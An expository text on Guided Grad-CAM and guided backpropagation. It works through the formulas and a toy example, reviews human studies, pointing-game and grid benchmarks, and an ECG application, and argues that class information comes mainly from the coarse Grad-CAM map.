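Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided map by a second map, Grad-CAM, which is blurry but changes clearly with the target class. The product keeps the guided map's sharp lines only where Grad-CAM is high. The class information comes from Grad-CAM, whereas subtracting one class's guided map from another's brings out class information that the guided maps already contain. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) proposed both Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM because they wanted a map that localises the target class and also shows fine detail.

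### One weight for each feature map

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of that layer, $Z$ the number of positions in it, and $y^c$ the logit of class $c$. Each feature map gets a weight, which is the average of the logit's gradient over all positions:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{i,j}}$$

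If the weight is positive, a small increase in activation across the whole feature map would raise the logit. A feature map that responds to floppy ears might have a positive weight for "dog" and a negative one for "cat". Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Negative totals tend to occur on objects of other classes, so the final ReLU helps separate the classes. When Selvaraju and colleagues left it out, the localisation error on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

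The first formula uses the ordinary gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried the guided rule there. The error fell slightly, to 59.14%, but the maps separated the classes less well. Most ImageNet photographs show only one class, so an error measured with boxes barely reflects this weaker separation. With the deconvnet's rule, the error rose to 83.95%.

Grad-CAM generalises Class Activation Mapping (CAM), an earlier method that requires a network to average each feature map over all positions and compute the logits from these averages in a single linear layer. In such a network, the gradient of a class logit with respect to a feature map is the same at every position and proportional to the map's weight for that class, so the two methods give the same result apart from the final ReLU and a constant factor. Grad-CAM also works without retraining on networks with several fully connected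 layers, such as VGG-16.

The map is coarse because it is only as large as the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. VGG-16 usually takes 224 × 224 pixel images, and four max-pooling layers each halve the width and height before that layer, leaving 14 × 14 positions. Grad-CAM therefore has 196 values for 50,176 pixels, one for each 16 × 16 square, which may be larger than a dog's eye. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation became progressively worse there, because those layers respond more to local patterns than to whole objects or their parts.

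### The product on a small grid

Suppose a photograph has a dog on the left and a cat on the right, and the last convolutional layer has two feature maps with 2 × 2 positions each:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

Let the gradients of the dog logit be

$$\frac{\partial y^{\text{dog}}}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial y^{\text{dog}}}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

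Their averages are 1 and −0.5, so the weighted sum and the Grad-CAM map for "dog" are

$$1\cdot A^1-0.5\cdot A^2=\begin{pmatrix}4&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing by the largest value puts the scores between 0 and 1, which gives 1 and 0.5 in the left column and zeros in the right. If the weights for "cat" are −0.5 and 1, the same steps give zeros in the left column and 0.5 and 1 in the right.

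Guided Grad-CAM enlarges this map to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided map. Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly. To keep the numbers simple, we can copy each value into a block of 2 × 2 pixels instead. Let the guided map be the same for both classes:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}8&2&6&0\\0&6&2&8\\4&0&0&6\\2&8&4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

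The two products are

$$\text{dog:}\;\begin{pmatrix}8&2&0&0\\0&6&0&0\\2&0&0&0\\1&4&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{cat:}\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0&3&0\\0&0&1&4\\0&0&0&6\\0&0&4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The two products share no highlighted pixels, although the guided map was identical for both classes. Someone who saw only the final images might think that the network had produced separate details for "dog" and "cat".

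Captum's *Guided GradCAM* lets the user choose the layer for the coarse map. The deconvnet can also replace guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues found the results similar but preferred guided maps, which had fewer artefacts.

A clear map for a class doesn't mean that the network gives that class a high probability. Rescaling the coarse map to run from 0 to 1 hides how strong it was. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat almost invisibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the dog and cat classes probabilities below $10^{-15}$. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and cat classes still highlighted the correct animals. They regard this as robustness, which is reasonable if we want to find the animals, but the maps are less helpful if we want to know why the network answered "airliner".

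### Can people name the class?

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell which class a map was for. They used VGG-16 and AlexNet, both fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC 2007, and chose validation photographs that contained exactly two annotated categories. For 90 combinations of a photograph and a category, they made four maps each, using guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, with and without Grad-CAM. They showed the 360 maps to 43 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked, "Which of the two object categories is depicted in the image?" The options were the two categories in the photograph.

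Each map received nine ratings, which makes 810 judgements per method and 3,240 in total. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| | Alone | Multiplied by Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% | 61.23% |
| Deconvnet | 53.33% | 61.23% |

A later version of the paper by Selvaraju and the same coauthors gives 60.37% for the deconvnet with Grad-CAM.

Guessing between two options would be right half the time. Workers shown the guided maps scored below that, but probably not by more than chance could explain. Nine people who look at the same map will often make the same mistake, so the effective sample may be closer to 90 than to 810, which would put the standard error for guessing at about five percentage points. The result is what we would expect if the guided map showed both objects and the workers had to guess which one was meant.

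The gain of almost 17 points shows that multiplying by Grad-CAM adds class information that people can use. However, the study did not include Grad-CAM alone, so we can't tell whether the fine detail contributed anything beyond making the highlighted object recognisable. Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet scored almost nine points apart on their own but nearly the same once each was multiplied by the coarse map, which suggests that the coarse map mattered most.

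An accuracy of 61% is also low, because almost anyone choosing between "dog" and "sofa" would answer correctly if the product showed only a dog. Many of the products must therefore have been hard to read or have shown both objects. Objects that touch, such as a rider and a horse, would be especially difficult to separate with a 14 × 14 grid.

*HIVE* (2021), a later set of human studies, tested Grad-CAM without the guided factor on a harder task. It showed participants maps of the same photograph for four classes and asked which map belonged to the correct class. Participants therefore had to compare maps, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues asked theirs to recognise an object in a single map. Accuracy fell slightly when participants also saw the class names. One possible explanation in *HIVE* is that the names led people to prefer maps that covered the named object well, and such coverage may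 be a poor guide to what the network predicted.

### Which network looks more reliable?

In a separate study, Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether maps help people choose the better of two networks. VGG-16 was more accurate than AlexNet on PASCAL VOC, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20. They used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so people could not tell from the predictions which network was better. For each photograph, 54 workers saw the predicted category and one map from each network, and rated which network seemed more reliable. The scale ran from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The order of the two networks varied at random.

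The average rating was 1.00 with guided maps and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, where 1 means "slightly more reliable". People favoured the more accurate network with both kinds of map, somewhat more strongly with Guided Grad-CAM.

But they may have preferred VGG-16 because its maps looked better. The first layer of AlexNet has 11 × 11 pixel filters, while VGG-16's are only 3 × 3. According to the theory of Nie, Zhang and Patel, small filters make it easier for guided backpropagation to copy the photograph, even in a network that has learned nothing. A worker who always chose the sharper map could have chosen the better network for the wrong reason. To rule this out, we could compare two copies of VGG-16 with different accuracies, for example because one was trained on less data. It would also help to include a pair in which the less accurate network had the sharper maps.

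### Where the fine detail comes from

At pixel $p$, the finished map for class $c$ is the coarse value times the guided value:

$$P^c(p)=L^c(p)\,G^c(p)$$

Take two nearby pixels $p$ and $q$ with about the same coarse value, one on a stripe of a cat's fur and the other between two stripes. The coarse value cancels when we compare them:

$$\frac{P^c(p)}{P^c(q)}\approx\frac{G^c(p)}{G^c(q)}$$

If the guided map is nearly the same for every class, this ratio is too. The choice of class then determines which region is bright, but not which lines stand out within it. In the small grid, the upper left block is 8, 2, 0 and 6 for "dog", and it would have the same pattern for any other class whose coarse map covered that corner.

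Selvaraju and colleagues defend the combination with the example of a "tiger cat". Grad-CAM finds the cat, but its map is too blurry to show why the network chose this kind of cat. Guided Grad-CAM also shows stripes, pointed ears and eyes, which Selvaraju and colleagues consider important for the prediction. They also studied VGG-16's mistakes by comparing the Guided Grad-CAM maps for the correct and predicted classes. In a photograph labelled "volcano", the network had predicted "sandbar" from the foreground, but the map for "volcano" still highlighted the volcano.

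The stripes may well matter for "tiger cat", but the product isn't evidence that they do. In their short paper, Selvaraju and colleagues call the guided maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" indistinguishable. So the stripes were already in the guided map for "boxer", a breed of dog, and multiplying by the Grad-CAM map only determined whether they stayed. If the coarse map for "Egyptian cat" covered the same animal, the product would show the same stripes. The volcano example depends only on location, which the coarse map supplies.

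The most practical result in the paper also needed only the coarse map. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles, and they did not need to know which lines in the face it used. After they added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on the test set rose from 82% to 90%.

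An edge detector returns the same picture for every class, but the region that Guided Grad-CAM highlights can change with the class. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls both guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "essentially edge detectors", partly because Adebayo and colleagues found that both fail the weight randomisation test. That description fits the fine factor of Guided Grad-CAM much better than the coarse one.

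Guided maps for different classes differ slightly, as Zhang and colleagues showed by subtraction. But multiplying by the coarse class map doesn't bring out this difference, because within a small region it scales the difference and the picture shared by all classes by the same factor.

### Errors in the coarse factor

Since the class information comes mainly from Grad-CAM, the product inherits Grad-CAM's errors. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) argues that Grad-CAM doesn't reflect the network's computations, because it averages the gradient over all positions before multiplying by the activations. In the small grid, the first feature map has an activation of 2 in the lower left, where the gradient of the dog logit is 0. A small change there would not affect the logit, but Grad-CAM still gives the position half the maximum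 score. HiResCAM multiplies the gradient and activation at each position before adding up the feature maps, so it gives this position a score of zero.

Workers on Mechanical Turk compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 photograph-class pairs, and tended to judge the Grad-CAM maps more focused on the object. The Grad-CAM maps were also larger and smoother. A map can thus look better to people because it spreads scores to parts of the object that the network didn't use. Multiplying it by a guided map would fill those parts with convincing detail.

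The product can also lose information. It is zero wherever the guided map is zero, however high the coarse score is. A patch of smooth fur or blue sky may disappear because it contains few edges, even if it affects the network's prediction.

### Does the detail add anything?

Selvaraju and colleagues masked one patch of each photograph after another, recorded how much the class score changed, and computed the rank correlation between these changes and each attribution map. The average correlation over 2,510 VOC photographs was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. Multiplying by the guided map improved Grad-CAM's correlation by only 0.007.

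The detail could still be relevant, since masking patches may be too crude a test. In their example pictures, Selvaraju and colleagues preferred masks of 35 × 35 pixels, each large enough to cover several stripes. If they used similar masks for the correlation, the correlation could not show which stripe mattered.

The combination looks much better in an experiment with a captioning network. For captions that described one part of a photograph, Selvaraju and colleagues divided the average score inside that part's box by the average score outside it. A uniform map would get 1. Guided backpropagation got 2.32, Grad-CAM 3.27 and Guided Grad-CAM 6.38.

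But multiplying two maps can raise this ratio even if the fine map doesn't depend on the caption. The guided map may have more lines inside the boxes simply because the boxes contain objects. If the two maps are otherwise unrelated, their ratios multiply, giving roughly 2.32 × 3.27 = 7.6. The measured ratio of 6.38 is somewhat lower, so we need not assume that the guided map contributed details specific to the caption.

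A direct test would hold the coarse map fixed and change only the fine one. We could multiply the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" by the guided map for "boxer", or by the output of an edge detector, and compare the result with the usual product. If people couldn't tell the two products apart, the fine map would add no visible class information.

To find out whether the detail matters to the network, we also have to change the photograph. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) argues that, in general, testing what a model relies on requires perturbing the input or searching for a sufficient subset of it. For Guided Grad-CAM, we could take two classes whose coarse maps cover the same animal, such as "tiger cat" and "Egyptian cat". We would blur the photograph along the brightest lines in the "tiger cat" product and measure how far the "tiger cat" logit falls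 relative to the "Egyptian cat" logit. As a control, we would blur equally strong edges elsewhere on the animal that have low guided scores.

If both changes had the same effect, the guided map would not be highlighting the lines that distinguish the two cats. If blurring the bright lines had a larger effect, we would repeat the test with the bright lines from the guided map for "boxer". If blurring those lines had an equally large effect, guided backpropagation would be highlighting lines that matter for the choice, but doing so regardless of the class it was computed for. The fine detail would carry information about its own class only if blurring the lines from the "tiger cat" map had the larger effect.

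## Scores on localisation benchmarks and in medical images

Most tests of guided maps measure whether the high scores fall on an object of the target class, which is simpler than testing whether a particular stripe in a cat's fur matters. The largest comparisons use the pointing game, which counts a hit when a map's highest-scoring pixel lies on such an object.

### Pointing scores on VOC and COCO

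Zhang and colleagues ran the pointing game on 4,952 photographs from VOC 2007 and 40,137 from COCO. They used three networks pretrained on ImageNet, VGG16, GoogLeNet and CNN-S (an improved version of AlexNet), and retrained only the output layer of each for the new categories.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, repeated the comparison to evaluate their own method, which searches for the smallest part of a photograph that keeps the class score at its original level. They converted the earlier networks from Caffe to PyTorch and ran the other methods in TorchRay.

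The repetition also makes it almost certain that the method Zhang and colleagues called "Deconv" was guided backpropagation. Their "Deconv" scores for VGG16 on VOC were 75.5% on all photographs and 52.8% on the difficult ones. Fong and colleagues got 75.9% and 53.0% for guided backpropagation, but 67.5% and 44.2% for the deconvnet. The COCO scores also match those for guided backpropagation, so the tables below list the "Deconv" row under that name.

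Each cell shows the percentage accuracy on all photographs, then on the difficult subset, where the target covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. The 2016 columns come from Zhang and colleagues and the 2019 columns from Fong and colleagues.

| VOC 2007 | CNN-S, 2016 | VGG16, 2016 | GoogLeNet, 2016 | VGG16, 2019 | ResNet-50, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
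| Centre of the image | 69.5 / 42.6 | 69.5 / 42.6 | 69.5 / 42.6 | 69.6 / 42.4 | 69.6 / 42.4 |
| Deconvnet | – | – | – | 67.5 / 44.2 | 68.6 / 44.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 73.1 / 45.9 | 75.5 / 52.8 | 74.3 / 49.4 | 75.9 / 53.0 | 77.2 / 59.4 |
| Plain gradient | 78.6 / 59.8 | 76.0 / 56.8 | 79.3 / 61.4 | 76.3 / 56.9 | 72.3 / 56.8 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 78.7 / 61.7 | 80.0 / 66.8 | 85.1 / 72.3 | 79.9 / 66.5 | 90.7 / 82.1 |
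| Grad-CAM | – | – | – | 86.6 / 74.0 | 90.4 / 82.3 |

| COCO | CNN-S, 2016 | VGG16, 2016 | GoogLeNet, 2016 | VGG16, 2019 | ResNet-50, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 27.7 / 19.4 | 27.7 / 19.4 | 27.7 / 19.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 | 27.8 / 19.5 |
| Deconvnet | – | – | – | 30.7 / 23.0 | 30.0 / 21.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 36.4 / 28.4 | 38.6 / 30.8 | 35.7 / 27.9 | 39.1 / 31.4 | 42.1 / 35.3 |
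| Plain gradient | 38.7 / 30.1 | 37.1 / 30.7 | 42.6 / 36.3 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 35.0 / 29.4 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 43.0 / 37.0 | 49.6 / 44.2 | 53.8 / 48.3 | 49.7 / 44.3 | 58.5 / 53.6 |
| Grad-CAM | – | – | – | 54.2 / 49.0 | 57.3 / 52.3 |

Guided backpropagation always scores higher than the rule that points at the centre, but on the full VOC set its lead is only 3.6 to 7.6 points. On the difficult VOC photographs, its lead ranges from 3.3 points with CNN-S to 17.0 with ResNet-50, while Grad-CAM leads the centre rule by 31.6 points with VGG16 and 39.9 with ResNet-50. RISE, which hides random parts of the photograph and doesn't use the network's internals, scored 75.1% on these photographs with VGG16, compared with 53.0% for guided backpropagation.

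Guided maps look much cleaner than plain gradient maps, but they don't reliably locate objects better. On the difficult VOC photographs, they scored lower than the plain gradient in four of the five columns, by up to 13.9 points. The ranking depends on the network, since the plain gradient does better with GoogLeNet but guided backpropagation does better on both datasets with ResNet-50.

The deconvnet did slightly worse than the centre rule on the full VOC set. Similarly, in Mahendran and Vedaldi's segmentation test, deconvnet maps did little better than a fixed blob in the middle of the image. With VGG16, guided backpropagation scored 8.4 points higher than the deconvnet, and the two rules differ at a ReLU only in the forward mask.

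### How a map that ignores the class can score well

A map can do well in the pointing game without depending on the target class. Suppose that of 100 photographs, 35 show only a dog, 35 show only a cat, and 30 show both. The map always points at the most conspicuous animal, whichever class we ask about. In the photographs with both animals, it points at the dog half the time and the cat half the time.

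For "dog", the map hits in all 35 photographs with only a dog and in 15 of the 30 with both, for 50 hits in 65 attempts. The counts are the same for "cat", so the final score is 77%. This is about as high as the guided maps' scores on VOC, although the map contains no information about the class.

The difficult subset removes most of this advantage. It excludes the 70 photographs with one animal because they contain no other category. In the remaining photographs, the map hits half the time if both animals are small. If the conspicuous animal covers more than a quarter of the image, only the other animal counts as a target, and the map misses it.

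We estimate that a map that ignores the class could score at most about 35% on COCO if objects don't overlap. Zhang and colleagues needed about 116,000 maps for the 40,137 photographs, or an average of 2.9 categories per photograph. A map that ignores the class has only one highest pixel per photograph, so it can hit at most one of those categories.

This baseline is only rough, because the published score averages over categories instead of over all the maps, and the 15-pixel margin allows one pixel to count for two neighbouring objects. Guided backpropagation scored between 35.7% and 42.1%, close to what we could expect from a map that ignores the class and almost always lands on some object. The contrastive method and Grad-CAM mostly scored well above this range, so they probably follow the target class. The plain gradient scored no better than guided backpropagation, at 35.0% to 42.6%,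 even though its maps change much more with the class.

A score near this limit doesn't prove that guided maps are unaffected by the choice of class, because maps that highlight the target in some photographs and miss every object in others could score the same. Khakzar and colleagues' restricted game provides more direct evidence. Guided backpropagation's score fell by only 1.2 points when a single map had to be used for every class in the photograph.

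### Whole objects and their parts

If a photograph has one main object, we may not need a class-sensitive map to find it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs with GoogLeNet. They turned each map into a box using a threshold they tuned separately for each method.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both failed on 41.6% of the photographs. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, failed on 48.1%, and the contrastive method on 57.0%. With the same network, the ranking was reversed in the pointing game on difficult VOC photographs, where the contrastive method scored 72.3%, CAM 61.9% and guided backpropagation 49.4%. A user who wants to outline the only animal in a photograph could therefore reasonably prefer guided backpropagation to CAM, even though it is worse at telling two animals apart.

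Another experiment used captions, which often mention both an object and something attached to it, such as "a man in a blue shirt". Zhang and colleagues trained GoogLeNet on six million stock photographs to predict about 18,000 tags. They then used 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k Entities, a dataset that links phrases in captions to boxes in the image. For each phrase, they averaged the maps of its words and used the result to rank 500 candidate regions, which a separate program had proposed without seeing the phrase.

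The table gives the percentage of phrases for which one of the five highest-ranked regions was correct.

| | People | Clothing | Body parts | Animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals ranked without a map | 36.1 | 30.1 | 9.9 | 50.8 | 37.8 |
| Plain gradient | 65.0 | 32.4 | 14.0 | 70.1 | 63.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 65.4 | 31.6 | 18.7 | 67.0 | 64.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 63.5 | 47.6 | 24.5 | 69.9 | 72.0 |

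Guided maps improve results by 29 points for people but only 1.5 for clothing. A likely reason is that clothes in a photograph usually have someone in them. If the "shirt" map looks much like the "man" map, the whole man or his face will rank above the shirt. The contrastive maps are slightly worse than guided maps for people and 16 points better for clothing. The plain gradient has almost the same weakness on clothing as guided backpropagation, so backward clipping can't be the only cause.

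### Grid tests at the same depth

Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method in each setting for their tests on 2 × 2 grids, using VGG11 and ResNet-18. The chance level on these grids is 0.25. Guided backpropagation and the other gradient-based methods all scored poorly when the maps were computed all the way back to the input pixels.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the tests to seven networks by adding VGG19, ResNet-152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet. The trends were the same, so within this group the poor result isn't limited to small or older networks.

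The usual comparison with Grad-CAM is not quite fair, because Grad-CAM explains only the layers after the last convolution, while a guided map goes back through the whole network. Rao and colleagues therefore applied every method at the same layers. At the last convolutional layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input separated the tiles about as well as Grad-CAM did, so their poor scores at the input pixels must be due to the earlier layers.

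Guided backpropagation did not catch up in this way. In five of the seven networks, the last convolutional layer feeds directly into an average over all positions. If $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ its number of positions and $w_k^c$ its weight for class $c$, the gradient of the logit at every position $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{i,j}}=\frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on position, so the map is flat and scores exactly 0.25. No ReLU lies between this layer and the logit, so guided backpropagation gives the same result as the plain gradient. Multiplying by the activation $A^k_{i,j}$, as gradient times input does, restores the location information. Zhang and colleagues had already noticed that guided and plain gradient maps were meaningless at GoogLeNet's last convolutional stage, and attributed this to the missing activations.

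In the two VGG networks, max-pooling follows the last convolutional layer, so the maps aren't flat. They show a noisy checkerboard pattern with only slightly higher scores in the right tile.

### When the right answer is known

Like the other gradient-based methods, guided backpropagation gets a nearly perfect score on DiFull, where the other tiles have no connection to the target logit.

Grad-CAM does worse on DiFull than on the ordinary grid. Rao and colleagues put the same class in two opposite corners, but only the upper left tile is connected to the logit they explain. If both tiles show a goldfish, the feature maps for goldfish are active in both. Grad-CAM averages each feature map's gradient over all positions, which removes the information that only one goldfish affects the logit, so it highlights both.

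This is a real error in Grad-CAM that guided backpropagation doesn't make. An edge detector would also fail, because it would draw the edges in all four tiles. Unlike an edge detector, then, guided backpropagation depends on which parts of the image are connected to the output. But in an ordinary network, most parts of a photograph are connected to every logit. Rao and colleagues call a high DiFull score necessary but not sufficient for a good attribution method.

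Another version, called DiPart, gives each tile its own classification layers but lets the convolutions overlap at the borders. The results were similar, with some attribution in a narrow strip around the target tile.

### Positive weights and positive signals

The best grid scores at the pixel level came from a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that uses the $z^+$ rule in most convolutional layers. This may seem surprising, because the $z^+$ rule ignores negative weights, and discarding negative values seemed to make guided maps similar for different classes.

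But the $z^+$ rule ignores negative weights and still passes on negative signals, while guided backpropagation uses all the weights and blocks negative signals. In this version of LRP, the fully connected layers treat positive and negative contributions equally, so the signal that reaches the convolutional layers can be positive over the dog and negative over the cat. The $z^+$ rule preserves these signs on the way to the pixels.

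For example, suppose that the signal for "dog" at the last convolutional layer is 3 over the dog. Over the cat it is 1 in one channel and −3 in another. The $z^+$ rule passes on all three values. If the lower layers add the two channels, the cat's tile gets −2. The grid score counts only positive attribution, so it is 3/3 = 1. Guided backpropagation removes the −3 and keeps the 1, so the cat's tile gets 1 and the score is 3/4 = 0.75.

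Rao and colleagues checked this explanation by varying a parameter $\gamma$ that gives positive contributions extra weight in the convolutional layers. Localisation at the pixels was poor for values up to 0.01 and good for higher values. The $z^+$ rule is the limit as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. They warn that at these higher values the maps depend largely on how well the last layer separates the tiles, and don't show the negative contributions in the layers below. In some equivalent versions of a network, the $z^+$ rule can give high scores to pixels that have no influence on the logit.

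Sixt and colleagues tested a mixed version of LRP in which the upper layers mainly affected the brightness of whole regions. The grid results suggest that this regional brightness is enough to find the right tile. They do not show whether the lines inside the tile are the right ones, which is also the open question for Guided Grad-CAM.

Keeping negative signals can also help when we smooth the finished map. On VGG networks, Rao and colleagues smoothed maps made by gradient times input, which concentrated positive scores in the correct tile and negative scores outside it. In a photograph of a dog and a wolf, the original map marked both animals, but the smoothed map gave positive scores only to the dog. Smoothing didn't help on ResNets or on a VGG with batch normalisation, which recentres the activations around zero. They didn't try it on guided maps, where it seems less promising because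 the negative scores come from the filters of the first layer and not from evidence against the class.

### Electrocardiograms as images

Objects in medical images are often small, and the doctor usually doesn't know in advance where to look. A small tumour resembles the targets in the difficult subset more than it resembles a dog that fills the frame. Doctors also need to know whether the map shows evidence for the diagnosis or just the anatomy.

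Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, used guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM on electrocardiograms (ECGs). People with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome have an extra electrical connection between the upper and lower chambers of the heart. Doctors can destroy it with a catheter, and they want to locate it first. An ECG records the heart's voltage from twelve views, called leads, and the shape of the signal depends on where the connection is.

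Ragonesi and colleagues used 8,842 simulated ECGs, all from a computer model of one healthy person's heart and torso. The simulation placed the extra connection at different points, and the network had to choose its location from 24 regions of the heart. In one version, the network received each ECG as an image, 200 time steps high and 12 leads wide. They chose this version for the attribution maps because it let them score each lead separately.

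The network's reported accuracy is above 95%, with a sensitivity of 94.32% and a specificity of 99.78%. These figures measure how well the network finds the extra connection in the heart, not how well a map finds the evidence in the ECG, although both tasks are called localisation. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time. The specificity is less impressive than it looks, because each wrong answer is a false alarm for only one of the 23 other regions. If the regions are equally common, an accuracy of 95% gives an average specificity of 99.8%, and random guessing gives 95.8%.

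There is no box or outline to compare the maps with. The simulation records exactly where the extra connection is, but nobody knows which part of the signal the network used to find it. Ragonesi and colleagues therefore compared the maps with what physiologists know about how the electrical signal spreads. They also combined the maps into an index of how informative each lead is. Lead V2 ranked highest, followed by aVF, V1 and aVL, and lead I ranked lowest. They analysed only ECGs that the network had classified correctly.

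The ranking agrees with an earlier simulation study by Gillette and colleagues, who found that the extra connection changed the signal most in V2. But the new study uses ECGs from that same simulation, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. The network may rely on V2, or the maps may be bright there because the signal has more pronounced shapes in that lead, since guided maps tend to copy the input. We could test this by hiding one lead at a time and measuring how much the accuracy falls. If the network relies on V2, hiding it should reduce accuracy the most.

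Guided maps may also be more sensitive to the class here than in VGG16. This network has only three convolutional layers, each with a ReLU, followed by an average over all positions and one layer that computes the logits. Suppose two feature maps have the weights 2 and −1 for one heart region, and −1 and 2 for another. Backward clipping at the last ReLU leaves only the first feature map for one region and only the second for the other. The two guided signals therefore start with no feature map in common, and they pass through only two more ReLU layers in which they could become alike. Changing the target region for the same ECG would show how different they remain.

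### How recent papers describe the maps

Recent descriptions of guided backpropagation disagree about whether its maps are class-specific, sometimes within the same paper. In *A Comparative Study of Explainable AI Methods*, Devireddy (2025) applied guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to ResNet-50 with photographs of seven animal species. Devireddy writes that the guided rule ensures "only positive, class-relevant features are propagated", but in a table of strengths and weaknesses notes that the method "does not highlight class-specific importance".

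The table is closer to the measurements. The first description leaves out pixels that lower the logit but can still get a positive score, as in the two-pixel network.

Devireddy also takes the visible feathers in the bird maps as a sign that the network depends on fine texture, and the sharp outline of a ladybird's shell as confirmation that it recognises the contour. The pictures can't support either conclusion, because a guided map from a network with random weights would show feathers and outlines too. The comparison has no localisation scores. Each of its seven photographs shows only one species, so it couldn't show whether the maps separate two classes.

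The 2026 survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is more sceptical of guided maps because of the weight randomisation test. Zheng and colleagues don't treat the maps as measures of how much each pixel matters. Ragonesi and colleagues combine guided maps with Grad-CAM, so their main scores don't depend on the guided map alone.

The pointing scores date from 2016 and 2019, and the grid tests from 2022 and 2023. All of them come from convolutional networks with ReLUs, whose designs were published between 2014 and 2017. Rao and colleagues suggest vision transformers as a direction for future work. These networks divide the image into patches and usually have no ReLUs, so a guided rule for them would first have to specify what to clip. The published scores therefore can't be assumed to apply to vision transformers.
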